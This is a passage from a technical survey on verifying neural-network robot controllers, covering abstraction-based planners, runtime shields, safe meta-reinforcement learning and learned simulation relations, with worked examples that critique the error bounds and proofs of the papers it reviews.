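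Suppose the family has slopes from −1.1 to −0.9 and b from 4.5 to 6, round numbers that make it much broader than the bay would need. Suppose also that training produces a network that follows u = 5.25 − x in the left half of the bay, then bends to a slope of −0.7. The right-hand piece is outside the family. The smallest repair is to reduce the bend until the slope is −0.9. This changes the input at the right end of the bay from −0.175 to −0.225, and by less everywhere else.

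Listing all the regions of a large network can take a very long time, but the networks in the library are small. The method excludes networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, because they have no flat pieces.

### Safety on a known map

*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) describes an earlier method that uses the projection for a single map known in advance. The software computes transitions as it would for ordinary inputs, except that they must cover every function in a family. It then uses the usual safety algorithm to remove unsafe cells and families.

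In the remaining cells, any network from a safe family keeps the robot away from the obstacles forever, no matter how badly it was trained. Since the arrows cover every position and every function, this is a simulation relation in the strict sense, specifically a memoryless concretization relation with the network as its interface.

Projection doesn't ensure that the robot reaches the goal. Sun and Shoukry use the abstraction to find safe families that might lead there, and steer the training towards them. They then have to verify the finished networks and retrain some of them if the robot doesn't arrive. The method also assumes that no disturbance acts on the robot. The goal and each obstacle are abstract states of their own, so moving an obstacle changes the abstraction's cells.

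### Choosing networks when the task arrives

The later planner uses cells that don't depend on the map. In principle, the software trains one network for each pair of a cell and a family, using a simulator that approximates the robot. The reward penalizes a quantity such as energy use, and also any difference between the network's output and the output of the function at the centre of the family.

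At runtime, the software receives the task and a correction to the simulator. The correction comes from Gaussian process regression, which fits a function to measurements and estimates the fit's uncertainty at each point. In the corrected model, the robot's next state is normally distributed around the predicted state.

The software uses this model to build a *Markov decision process*, a finite model in which each input leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. Here t(q′ | q, P) is the probability that the robot lands in cell q′ if it starts at the centre of cell q and applies the central function of family P. The software also translates the formula into an automaton and pairs each cell q with each automaton state s.

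It then selects the networks by dynamic programming, working backwards from a deadline of H steps. Let V_k(q, s) be the best achievable probability of completing the task by the deadline, starting from q and s at step k. This probability is 1 if s is an accepting state, which means that the task is complete. At the deadline it is 0 for all other states. At earlier steps it is

V_k(q, s) = max over P of Σ t(q′ | q, P) · V_{k+1}(q′, s′),

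where the sum runs over all cells q′, and s′ is the automaton's state after it reads the label of q′. The family P that gives the maximum determines which network drives the robot from cell q at step k. The selection depends on s as well as on the position, which gives the planner the memory that a patrol needs and that a single network reading only the position lacks.

| Change in the task | What the software recomputes |
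|---|---|
| New starting position | Nothing, because it has V₀ for every cell |
| Goal or obstacles moved | Labels and selection of networks |
| New formula | Automaton and selection of networks |
| Different dynamics | Transition probabilities and selection of networks |

If the selection includes an untrained network, the software copies the most similar network in the library, trains the copy briefly and projects it into the new family.

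### How far the computed probability can be off

The main theorem, Theorem V.1, compares the true probability that the robot satisfies the formula φ with the computed one:

|P(φ) − V₀(q, s)| ≤ H · Z · Δ.

Z is the number of automaton states, and Δ is the largest value, over all cells, of

Λη + BLη + √(m(n + 1)) · r · B · ρ.

Here η is the width of the cells and ρ the width of the boxes for K and b. Λ bounds how fast the distribution of the next state changes with the robot's position, and B bounds how fast it changes with the input. L is the steepest slope of the networks in the cell, r is the greatest distance of any state from the origin, and n and m are the numbers of state variables and inputs.

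The computed probability is for a robot that is always at the centre of its cell and applies the central function of the family. The first term of Δ allows for the robot being elsewhere in the cell, the second for the network's output varying across the cell, and the third for the difference between the network and the central function. The proof works backwards from the deadline and adds these errors once per step.

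For a path of 35 steps and an automaton with three states (under way, arrived, crashed), H · Z is 105. Computing the probability of success to within 0.1 then requires Δ to be below about 0.00095. The factor Z appears because the proof adds the error over all automaton states. But for each next position the automaton moves to exactly one state, so only one term of the sum is nonzero, and HΔ would be a valid bound. Even then, Δ would have to be below 0.0029.

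Such values require extremely fine grids. Suppose the error in the corridor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the robot's position shifts slightly, the area between the old and new bell curves is about 8 times the shift in metres, so Λ and B are both about 8. For lines with a slope of −1, the first two terms total 16η. A value of 0.00095 then requires cells 0.06 millimetres wide, or nearly 170,000 cells for ten metres of corridor.

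With half-metre cells, the theorem's two terms add up to 8, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For the line u = c − x, the computed probabilities are exactly right, because the next position is c plus the error wherever in the cell the robot starts. The sum is too large because the theorem adds the sizes of the position and input effects, which cancel in this case.

The bound also gets worse as the robot becomes more precise. Halving the noise doubles Λ and B, and without noise neither has a finite value, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that moves exactly as predicted.

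The theorem's guarantee comes from the model and the dynamic programming, and doesn't depend on how well the networks perform in training. An untrained network would have much the same guarantee after projection, and the central function of the family, a single linear formula, would have a slightly better one because the third term disappears. Training can still make the networks use less energy or imitate an expert.

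A second theorem bounds the difference between the planner's probability of success and that of the best possible controller. The bound has a similar form and also shrinks to zero as the grids become finer. On fine enough grids, a low computed probability therefore means that no controller would do much better, provided the families can produce every input that the motor allows. If the computed probability is below a required level p, the software can make both grids twice as fine and try again. It stops only when the computed probability reaches p, so it may never stop if no controller can reach that level.

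Both theorems also assume that every point in a cell has the same label, so obstacle borders must follow cell borders. New floor plans will rarely fit the grid this well. With cautious labels, the first theorem still gives a lower bound on the probability of success in reach-avoid tasks, but, as usual, some free floor space is treated as blocked.

The theorem gives an error bound rather than a strict simulation relation, because the transition probabilities are correct only at the centre of each cell. Elsewhere in the cell, the robot's probabilities differ slightly. The theorem is therefore similar to the (ε, δ) relations, in which the match may fail with a small probability at each step.

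### Tests in new workspaces

Sun and Shoukry simulated a wheeled robot that drives at a constant 0.3 metres per second and controls only its steering. They divided its heading into eight intervals and the four parameters of its controller into 240 families, which is fewer than four divisions per parameter on average. They trained on one workspace with a goal and obstacles. The software identified the 658 networks this task needed and trained only those, each with one hidden layer of six neurons. Training and projecting the networks took 2,368 seconds.

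They then tested the planner in five unseen workspaces with similar obstacles. The 2024 version added a sixth, with a very different number and arrangement of obstacles. The robot reached the goal without a collision on every path they show. In one workspace, the path took 35 steps and needed 28 networks that were not in the library. The software trained each of these for 80 episodes instead of 800, and finished all 28 in 10.5 seconds. A path of 35 steps uses at most 35 networks, so at least four-fifths of the networks that drove the robot were trained after the task was known.

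For these workspaces, Sun and Shoukry show individual trajectories but don't report failure rates. They don't report a value of HZΔ for any experiment, but we can estimate one from the grid. Its eight heading intervals each cover 45 degrees. If the noise in the heading had a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the first term of Δ alone would raise the bound for the 35-step path to about 380. Lowering the bound to 0.1 on this grid would require enough noise to make the next heading practically random. The theorem therefore provides no useful guarantee for these runs, although the planner may be far more reliable than the bound suggests.

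The 2024 version reports success rates for one test, in a workspace with five obstacles. The networks had trained in an empty workspace, and the robot started from 50 random states. The success rate rose with finer grids, as one would expect from the theorems.

In another simulation, Sun and Shoukry compared the planner with networks trained to imitate an expert controller on a known map. They found starting positions from which the imitating networks hit obstacles, and the planner drove safely from the same positions. They chose these positions because imitation failed there, so the comparison doesn't show how often either method fails.

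They also tested the planner on a small robotic car. They trained the networks only on a simple textbook model of a car, and used measurements from the real one only to correct that model. When they removed part of an obstacle after the first lap, the software reselected its networks in 0.47 seconds and found a better route. Motion-capture cameras supplied the car's position, so the test didn't include the perception errors discussed in the previous section.

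The last comparison was with PEARL, a *meta-learning* algorithm, which trains on several tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. Both methods trained on four workspaces that differed in the position of two obstacles. The three unseen workspaces were difficult for meta-learning because no path that solved a training task could be bent into a solution without crossing an obstacle. With the planner, the car reached the goal safely in all three. PEARL's path was safe in a training workspace but unsafe in each of the three unseen ones, even after collecting 100 trajectories there.

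The planner had the new map and a model of the car, so it could work out a route before the car moved, while PEARL had to infer the layout from its trajectories. The result is good evidence for planning with a map, but it doesn't show how much the restricted networks contributed.

### Run times and dimensions

With 4,096 cells and 900 families, the full library would contain about 3.7 million networks. In the tests with this many cells, training one network took 0.9 seconds on average, so training them all would take more than five weeks on the single processor core that Sun and Shoukry used. They therefore train only the networks that a task needs.

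Selecting the networks can also take a long time. In the 2022 version, Sun and Shoukry report that with 1,000 cells and 100 families, building the model took 10 seconds and selecting the networks took 22 seconds. With 4,096 cells and 900 families, building the model took under three minutes, but selecting the networks took 57 minutes. The 0.47 seconds for the car is therefore not typical of larger problems.

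They also tested systems with up to ten dimensions. For the ten-dimensional system, which had 59,049 cells, the software took 26 minutes to build the model and 7 minutes to select the networks. On a uniform grid, that is only three cells per axis (3¹⁰ = 59,049). In the corridor, each of three cells would be more than three metres wide. Their two-dimensional system had 324 cells, or 18 per axis. The error bound grows with cell width, so the test shows that the software can process ten dimensions, but not that the guarantee is useful there.

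In these tests, the software considered only 25 families in each cell. The method chooses the families whose outputs are closest to those of a network that imitates expert demonstrations. The demonstrations must be of the new task, so they may not exist if nobody has performed it before.

Sun and Shoukry acknowledge most of these limits. They write that the computations at runtime "weaken the notion of 'generalization to unseen tasks'", and that the guarantee assumes the correction to the simulator is right. The planner also needs a deadline, so it can't guarantee that a robot patrols forever. But they still conclude that the method removes the need for online monitoring and runtime filters. That conclusion seems too strong, because the planner's bound is so loose and its model may be wrong.

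### Compressing a finished controller

Networks can also store a controller that a synthesis algorithm has already found. The algorithm usually produces a table of the permitted inputs for every winning cell, and this table may not fit in the memory of a small onboard computer. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, train a network to replace the table. The network trains on every row, so there are no unseen cells, but it still makes some mistakes. The controller loses its guarantee unless these mistakes are corrected.

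To correct the network, they run it on every winning cell. Wherever it picks a forbidden input, they store a permitted one for that cell in a small table of exceptions. The network together with this table is a correct controller. This check is possible because the network receives only cells, of which there are finitely many. The networks in Sun and Shoukry's library receive exact positions and therefore need the projection.

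The permitted inputs for a cell can be far apart, which makes them hard to approximate. In one example, −3, −2, 2 and 3 are all permitted but nothing between −2 and 2 is, so a network that learned their average would output 0, which is forbidden. Majumdar and colleagues therefore have the network score every input separately and pick the one with the highest score.

They also compress the abstraction, using a network that predicts the centre and size of the set of successors for each cell and input. They find the largest error over all cells and inputs and enlarge every predicted set by that amount. This can only add arrows, so the abstraction remains sound, but a few bad predictions make the whole abstraction more conservative. A second version predicts the corners of each set and stores exceptions in a table, as they do for the controller. It needs more memory but adds fewer arrows.

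On the test problems, the method reduced the memory needed for synthesis by a factor of about 131,000 on average, and the memory needed for the finished controller by a factor of about 7,100. Training the networks beforehand requires extra computation. For a new task, engineers can keep the compressed abstraction, but they have to train a network for the new controller and check every winning cell again.

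## Runtime filters around an untrusted policy

A designer who can't restrict a network during training can still check each of its outputs before the motor receives it. A *shield* uses an abstraction to make this check. It allows the policy's output if the robot can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a different input. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea to reinforcement learning.

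### What the shield checks

A shield can be built from the result of the safety algorithm in the first section. When the algorithm stops, the remaining cells form the *winning region*, the largest set of cells from which a controller can keep the abstraction safe forever. An input is permitted in a cell if all its arrows from that cell end inside this region. At each step, the policy proposes an input, and the shield passes it on if it is permitted in the robot's current cell. Otherwise, the shield applies a permitted input, such as the one closest to the proposed input.

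In the empty corridor with one-metre cells, all ten cells are in the winning region. If the robot is at 8.9 metres and the policy proposes +1, the robot would land between 9.7 and 10.1 metres, possibly in the end wall. The abstraction has an arrow from cell 8 to cell 10, so the shield applies 0 instead, and the robot ends up between 8.7 and 9.1 metres. Because the shield uses only the robot's cell, it would also replace +1 at 8.1 metres, even though the robot could get no further than 9.3 metres.

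Some cells without obstacles are outside the winning region. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone in a wind that can push it north-east. In the cell just in front of a building, the wind can carry the drone into the building whether it flies north or east. The algorithm excludes that cell, then works backwards to exclude cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

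Since the arrows cover every move the robot can make, permitted inputs never take it out of the winning region. This holds for any policy, including a network trained on other floor plans or a program written to crash the robot. For a new floor plan, engineers relabel the cells and recompute the winning region but can leave the policy unchanged. The robot has to start inside the region, and, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, a shield can't prevent harm from anything its model leaves out.

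### Why a shield does not ensure arrival

A policy that waits in cell 4 forever never triggers the shield. No single wait prevents the robot from reaching the goal, since it could still set off at the next step. A single table of permitted inputs can describe exactly the controllers that keep the abstraction safe, because any sequence of choices from the table is safe, but no such table can describe exactly the controllers that reach the goal. It would have to permit waiting in cell 4, since a controller may wait there for a while before moving on, and it would then also permit waiting forever.

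A deadline removes this difficulty. Könighofer and colleagues count "the UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property. If the model includes a clock, a shield can enforce this property by taking over the steering when time runs short.

A single table also fails if the specification tolerates a small risk, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose a robot reaches one of two junctions with equal probability. At each junction, one turn is safe and the other ends in a crash, and the specification permits a crash probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the bad turn at only one junction is acceptable, whichever junction it is. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy would therefore have to allow both bad turns, but a policy that takes the bad turn at both junctions always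 crashes.

Ordinary shields avoid this problem by allowing no risk. With normally distributed errors, however, every input in the corridor carries some risk, so an ordinary shield would permit none of them. Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep the total risk below the limit and permit more as they process more recorded runs, but they may need very many runs.

### One shield for each obstacle

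An ordinary shield fits only one set of labels. A robot that discovers obstacles as it drives would need a new winning region after each discovery, and computing one takes time. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) do much of this computation offline.

The method starts with a finite list of regions that might be forbidden, such as every cell where a crate could stand. Any combination may occur, so n regions give 2ⁿ possible specifications. Before the robot sets off, the software builds an abstraction with a feedback refinement relation and computes one shield for each region, as if it were the only obstacle. This takes n shield computations instead of 2ⁿ. When the robot finds out which obstacles are present, the software selects their shields and keeps only the inputs that all of them permit.

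This intersection is not yet a shield, for the same reason that certificates for single walls could not simply be combined. Suppose crates leave a gap from 3 to 4.5 metres in the corridor, and the abstraction has half-metre cells.

| Robot's position (m) | Permitted by the shield for the left crates | Permitted by the shield for the right crates | Permitted by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.5 | +1 | −1, 0 | None |
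| 3.5 to 4 | 0, +1 | −1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 0, +1 | −1 | None |

In the middle cell, both shields permit input 0, which tells the robot to stand still. But the floor's error can then push the robot into either outer cell, where the shields have no input in common. The software must therefore also remove 0 from the middle cell, which leaves no permitted input anywhere in the gap. If the gap is 2 metres long instead, every cell has a common input whose arrows stay inside the gap, so the intersection is already a correct shield.

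To find such dead ends, the software redirects every input that the intersection forbids to an artificial unsafe state and runs the safety algorithm again. Corsi and colleagues prove that this yields the same permitted inputs as a computation from scratch on the same abstraction. It is faster because the offline shields have already excluded many arrows that the algorithm would otherwise examine.

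### Driving into unknown territory

Corsi and colleagues use this method for a vehicle that can see only a small square around itself. The vehicle might be unable to avoid an obstacle just outside the square, so the shield treats a strip around the edge as a wall. The shield permits only inputs after which the vehicle can stay inside the visible area forever.

After a step, the view shifts and may reveal an obstacle that leaves the new shield without a permitted input at the vehicle's position. The vehicle then continues with the old shield, which is still valid because the obstacles don't move and the shield keeps the vehicle inside the area already observed. The software switches to a new shield as soon as the vehicle is in that shield's winning region. If a shield exists for the first view, the vehicle always has a permitted input, but the proof doesn't cover people or other moving obstacles.

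In simulation, the view was a square two units wide, the vehicle moved at up to 0.4 units per second, and the model allowed for small errors in the vehicle's position and heading. With the coarsest grid, the list contained 400 cells, so preparing a shield for every combination would have taken 2⁴⁰⁰ computations. The offline phase took about three minutes on this grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Corsi and colleagues then ran the shields with a learned controller on 70 random navigation tasks. The vehicle never hit an obstacle, as the theory predicts. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. Adapting was almost always faster than computing a new shield from scratch, and up to five times faster on the finest grid.

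However, the vehicle's time step was 0.1 seconds, so an adaptation that takes a second lasts ten steps. A real vehicle could safely keep driving with the old shield in the meantime, but only inside the area it had seen earlier. Corsi and colleagues also mention that the vehicle sometimes got stuck, but they don't report how often.

Changes in the dynamics require a different kind of adaptation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields that tighten their bounds on unknown quantities as measurements arrive but keep the safety condition fixed.

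### Learning safety across tasks without an abstraction

Meta-learning, the approach behind PEARL, can handle safety without building an abstraction. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) penalizes violations over a series of increasingly risky tasks. It reports fewer violations on later tasks, but the method has no mechanism for blocking unsafe actions.

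Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, prove a safety guarantee, assuming that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and that a single policy satisfies the safety constraint on all tasks with a margin ξ. In training, their algorithm collects enough sample tasks that almost any new task will closely resemble one of them. It learns a good policy for each sample task and one cautious policy for all of them.

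On the new task, the agent starts with the cautious policy. It then tries the most promising of the other policies on a small, randomly chosen share of runs. If the results match what training predicted, the agent increases that share; otherwise, it discards the policy and tries the next. With high probability, the constraint holds throughout.

The constraint limits only the average cost over many runs, though, so single runs may violate safety. In the test, a robot crosses a 7 × 7 grid. Each entry into an unsafe cell incurs a cost of 10, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the average total may be at most 1.5. If a policy enters an unsafe cell once in a quarter of its runs, after five steps, its average cost is about 1.48, so it counts as safe. A shield would block every action for which it could not rule out such an entry.

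The price in reward is what the agent loses while it is still cautious. Compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, the total loss over K runs is at most of the order of

√(C·K) / ((1 − γ)²ξ) + εK / ((1 − γ)³ξ),

where γ is the discount factor, ε is how closely the sample tasks have to match a new one, and C is the number of sample tasks needed to cover most of the distribution. The first term grows more slowly than K, so the loss per run shrinks, but the second leaves a small permanent loss. C can grow exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks differ, and training then helps little. In the grid test, the tasks differed only in how often the robot moved at random. On ten new tasks, all four methods met the constraint, and Ni and Kamgarpour's lost about half as much reward as the best of the other three.

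Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, limit the violations in each run instead of their average cost. Their agent has a *belief* b, a probability for each task it might be facing, and updates it after every observation. The safety value V(x, b) is the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever from state x with belief b. It is 0 if x is unsafe, and otherwise

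V(x, b) = max over u of Σ P(o | x, b, u) · V(x′, b′),

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and x′ and b′ are the state and belief after o.

Suppose crates block the corridor from either 5 metres or 7 metres onwards, and the robot assigns a 90% probability to 7 metres. If it can detect crates only by touching them, any plan to drive past 5 metres has a safety value of at most 0.9. If it can detect them from a metre away, it can approach and check first, with a safety value of 1. A shield would treat everything beyond 5 metres as blocked until the robot had detected that it was free.

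The equation is exact, but Li and colleagues' agent uses neural networks to estimate both the belief and the safety value, so they can measure its safety only by experiment. The agent replaces the policy's action when the estimated safety value is too low. Li and colleagues also assume that new tasks come from the training distribution. In one test, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. On 30 new target speeds, violations were close to zero, while a robot trained with ordinary meta-learning often exceeded the limit.

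The agent earned about as much reward as ordinary meta-learning when the target speed was below the limit, but gave up reward to stay safe when the target was above it. At a target of 3, any safe agent has to run at least 1.5 below the target. The speed limit was the same in training and testing, so this test covers new goals but not new obstacles.

### When the shield gets in the way

A shield can keep a robot safe but prevent it from completing a new task. A policy that learned to drive straight to its goal will keep outputting that action when a crate blocks the way. If the shield always applies the closest permitted input, the robot may stay in front of the crate even though there is room to drive around it. Corsi and colleagues call choosing the best replacement input an open problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes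 a related fault, chattering, in which the policy and the filter pull the robot back and forth.

With some shields, no policy can guarantee success at a task. The corridor shield with one-metre cells forbids +1 in cell 8. A robot that has to settle in the last two metres needs +1 at 8.1 metres, because an error could otherwise push it out of the goal. So no policy can guarantee that the robot settles there with this shield, although half-metre cells would make it possible.

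Oh and colleagues reply that safety need not reduce performance if the policy trains with the filter. They consider a *perfect* filter, which intervenes only if an action could take the system out of the largest safe set. This filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe. The best performance achievable with the filter therefore matches that of the best safe policy, and a learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it.

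They tested this with a simulated car on two tasks, with five random seeds each. One of their filters simulated each proposed action, followed by an attempt to stop, and intervened if the car couldn't stop safely. With this filter, the car never violated a constraint, even in training, and earned at least as much reward as it did with the unfiltered methods. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through.

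This reply answers the objection for new goals if there is time to train. One filter works for any number of goals, but only while the dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same. A new obstacle requires a new filter, which an already trained policy has not trained with. The coarse corridor shield is also an imperfect filter for the real robot, so training can't recover everything the shield forbids.

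A shield can also push the policy towards the goal. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does this for policies that sample their actions from a probability distribution. The shield counts how often the robot has passed up a chance to make progress. It adds this count, multiplied by a parameter γ, to the probability of the useful actions, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the corridor policy picks +1 only 1% of the time and otherwise stands still, then with γ = 0.1, five missed chances raise this to 34%. The robot therefore reaches its goal eventually. Users can also add new goals while it is running.

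The new goals must be achievable together from where the robot is. Anand and colleagues also assume that the shield has the system's exact transition graph, not an abstraction with extra transitions. They leave to future work how to build abstractions that are safe to use for both safety and liveness.

If no controller can meet a specification, the specification has to change. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) include assumptions about the environment in the specification and monitor them at runtime. When an assumption fails, their software rewrites the specification to keep the goals achievable, weakening a goal only if necessary. In a pump-control problem and an Atari game, agents with this shield earned nearly the best possible reward and always satisfied the current specification,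 while fixed controllers often did much worse. However, a weakened goal may not be enough for the user who set the original one.

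## Simulation relations and state representations learned from data

Most of the methods described so far start from a model of how the machine moves. Engineers often have only a simulator or recorded runs, from which they can try to learn the relation, the abstraction or the states themselves. The main obstacle is that a simulation relation covers every state, while a data set contains only finitely many.

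### A relation made of two networks

*Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) begins with two given systems. The *source* is a simple machine that engineers already know how to control, and the *target* is a more complicated one. The source serves as the abstraction, although its states are continuous. Both systems are black boxes, meaning software that returns the next state for any state and input.

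The goal is an ε-approximate simulation relation, which keeps the outputs of the two systems, such as their positions, within ε of each other. One network gives each pair of a target state x and a source state y a score g(x, y) between 0 and 1. Two states are related if their outputs are at most ε apart and their score is at least 0.5. A second network, the interface K(x, y, v), turns the source's input v into an input for the target.

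The interface must work for every v because nobody knows in advance which controller will run on the source. For a new goal, engineers design a new controller for the source and leave both networks unchanged. Nadali and colleagues see this as useful for old controllers that people trust for reasons they cannot fully write down. The drawback is that the target must simulate the source on board, because K takes y as an input.

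The networks train on a grid of sampled pairs whose outputs are at most ε apart. With a score margin m and an output margin c, the conditions are:

1. every sampled initial state of the source has a possible partner with a score of at least 0.5 + m;
2. a pair scores at least 0.5 + m if its outputs will be less than ε − c apart after the next step;
3. a pair scores below 0.5 − m if its outputs will be further apart than that;
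4. if a pair scores at least 0.5 + m, the next pair scores higher by at least m.

Training alternates between the score network, which learns to classify pairs, and the interface network, which learns to bring the next outputs together. It stops when the conditions hold for all samples and the grid is fine enough for the argument that follows.

### From samples to all states

Suppose a road's height changes by at most 10 centimetres per metre, and surveyors measure it every metre. If the road is at least 5 centimetres above the flood line at each measured point, it is never below the line, because every point is within half a metre of a measurement.

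The 10 centimetres per metre is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. If L is the constant for the score and e is the spacing of the samples, the score at any point differs from the score at the nearest sample by at most Le/2. Nadali and colleagues therefore require Le/2 ≤ m. Similar inequalities cover the next score and the next outputs. They prove that if all the inequalities and training conditions hold, the networks form an ε-approximate simulation relation for every state.

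Engineers can bound a network's Lipschitz constant from its weights, but they also need to know the constants of the two machines. Nadali and colleagues suggest estimating unknown constants from samples. The guarantee then depends on an estimate that may be too low, because the samples can miss the steepest slope. For example, a narrow crack in the floor could lie between two samples.

They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, the source was a car with a position and a heading, driving at a constant speed of 1, and the target was a car that also had a steering angle and a variable speed. Training used 50 million samples with ε = 0.02 and took 20 minutes. In the second, they transferred control from a single inverted pendulum to a double one, using 1.5 million samples with ε = 0.05, and training took 12 hours.

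The car study cannot satisfy the theorem's premises as printed. Suppose the two cars are in the same place with the same heading. If the target is moving at speed 1, the cars stay together, so with m = 0.3 the pair must score at least 0.8. If the target is standing still, the source will be 0.1 away after one step, which is five times ε. No input can prevent this, because the inputs don't affect the target's position until the following step, so this pair must score below 0.2.

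About 500 sampled speeds lie between these two cases. Each must score either at least 0.8 or below 0.2, so the score must jump by more than 0.6 between some pair of neighbouring speeds. The network's Lipschitz constant is 23 and the speeds are 0.002 apart, so the score can change by at most 0.046 between neighbours. Condition 4 also fails, because a score of 0.8 would have to rise to 1.1.

The argument from samples to states doesn't need these strict conditions. It would be enough to require that every sampled pair scoring at least 0.5 − Le/2 has close next outputs and a next score far enough above 0.5. Whether networks can meet these weaker conditions for the two cars is an open question.

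### Noise without a deadline

*Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) adds noise to both systems. It replaces the score with a network D(x, y) whose value is at least log(1 + the distance between the outputs). The interface must keep D from rising on average, whatever the source does.

The probability that D ever reaches a level c is then at most D₀/c, where D₀ is its starting value. The same inequality limits false alarms in the betting monitor. This bound holds over any number of steps, whereas the guarantee from an (ε, δ) relation weakens with every step. Such a bound is possible only if noise cannot raise D from its minimum, so the pairs with the lowest D must form an absorbing set.

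For a transfer between two cars similar to those in the 2024 study, Nadali and colleagues report that the positions stay within 1 unit of each other with probability at least 0.9287, at 99% confidence. In 10,000 simulated runs of 300 steps, 52 exceeded this distance. The cars' workspace was 10 units wide, and a margin of 1 unit around each obstacle closes every gap narrower than 2 units. For the pendulums, they report that the distance stays within 0.1 with probability at least 0.8567, and 867 of 10,000 runs exceeded that limit.

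The runs agree with the bounds, but the proof again has a gap. The training condition requires D to fall on average by a fixed amount from every sampled pair. The sampled pair with the lowest D would then need a successor with a lower D. The theorem's margins imply that another sampled pair near this successor would also have a lower D, which contradicts the first pair having the lowest.

The confidence level is also flawed, because it applies to one pair and one input at a time, while the relation must hold for all pairs and inputs at once. The calculation also treats the 40,000 combinations of noise values (200 for each car) as independent. With only 200 independent values, the same inequality gives no useful bound.

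### How the number of samples grows

Sample grids grow with dimension in the same way as grids of cells, but here the dimension is the total number of variables in both systems, because each sample is a pair of states. The two cars have eight variables in total, so halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 256.

The table gives the number of pairs needed to cover the reported state sets at the reported spacing. The 2024 figures are lower because that method needs only pairs with close outputs.

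| Transfer | Variables per pair | Spacing e | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a line (2025) | 3 | 0.01 | 10⁷ |
| Pendulums (2024) | 6 | 0.015 | 10⁹ |
| Pendulums (2025) | 6 | 0.001 | 10¹⁸ |
| Cars in the plane (2024) | 8 | 0.002 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Cars in the plane (2025) | 8 | 0.002 | 6 × 10²⁷ |

The 50 million samples for the cars in 2024 are therefore far too few. Checking all the required pairs at a billion per second would take more than 100,000 years, even with only one source input per pair. The margins would permit a coarser spacing of about 0.0145, but that still requires around 5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. The 1.5 million samples for the pendulums are also too few, by a factor of about 600.

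Nadali and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows exponentially with dimension. In the 2025 version, they also trained networks for a ship with six state variables and a source system with three, but gave no guarantee because one would have required too many samples. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the lack of guarantees outside the sample as a central challenge for neural certificates.

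The method is still useful because it transferred a controller to the five-variable car, while standard synthesis software could solve the task only for the three-variable one. Engineers can test the transferred controller or put a shield around it, but the theorem doesn't yet certify it.

### Learning the error or the arrows

Another option is to keep an existing model and learn how wrong it is. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound the difference between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do the same for noisy simulators.

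Engineers can then treat the simulator as the model plus a disturbance whose limit depends on the state and input, and apply ordinary synthesis. In the corridor, the limit could be 0.2 metres on the rough tiles and 0.3 metres on the smooth ones, so the robot would need the larger safety margin only on the smooth tiles. The guarantee applies to the simulator, though, and the real machine may differ from it.

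In *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021) learn the transitions of an abstraction from random samples. They assume that the system is deterministic and that they can run it from any state with any input, but they don't need a Lipschitz constant. For each cell and input, they sample states from the cell, record where the input takes them, and choose a set of successor cells that contains the resulting states.

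The guarantee is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. With high confidence, the chosen arrows are right for all but a small share μ of the states in each cell. If C is the number of sets that the method could choose from, N the number of combinations of cell and input, and δ the permitted probability of error for the whole abstraction, it is enough to take

M ≥ (1/μ) · ln(C · N/δ)

samples for each combination, provided that the chosen set contains all the sampled results.

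With half-metre cells, the corridor has 20 cells and three inputs, so N is 60. If the successors always form an unbroken row of cells, C is 210. With μ = δ = 0.01, M is about 1,400 samples per combination, or 84,000 in total. A system with five such dimensions needs about 4,700 samples per combination, only three times as many, but has 160,000 times as many cells, so the total still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

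The remaining share μ is harmless if the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in a cell, but a controller can keep returning the robot to the same spot. On a floor without errors, a patrol that alternates between +1 and −1 visits the same two points for ever. If a loose tile covering one per cent of a half-metre cell, or 5 millimetres, throws the robot off course, and one of the two points is on that tile, the abstraction is wrong at every second step.

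Devonport and colleagues restrict their method to specifications with a deadline. Other data-driven abstractions assume more about the system to get stronger guarantees. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) constructs an approximate alternating simulation relation. It models the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process and assumes a limit on how fast that part can vary.

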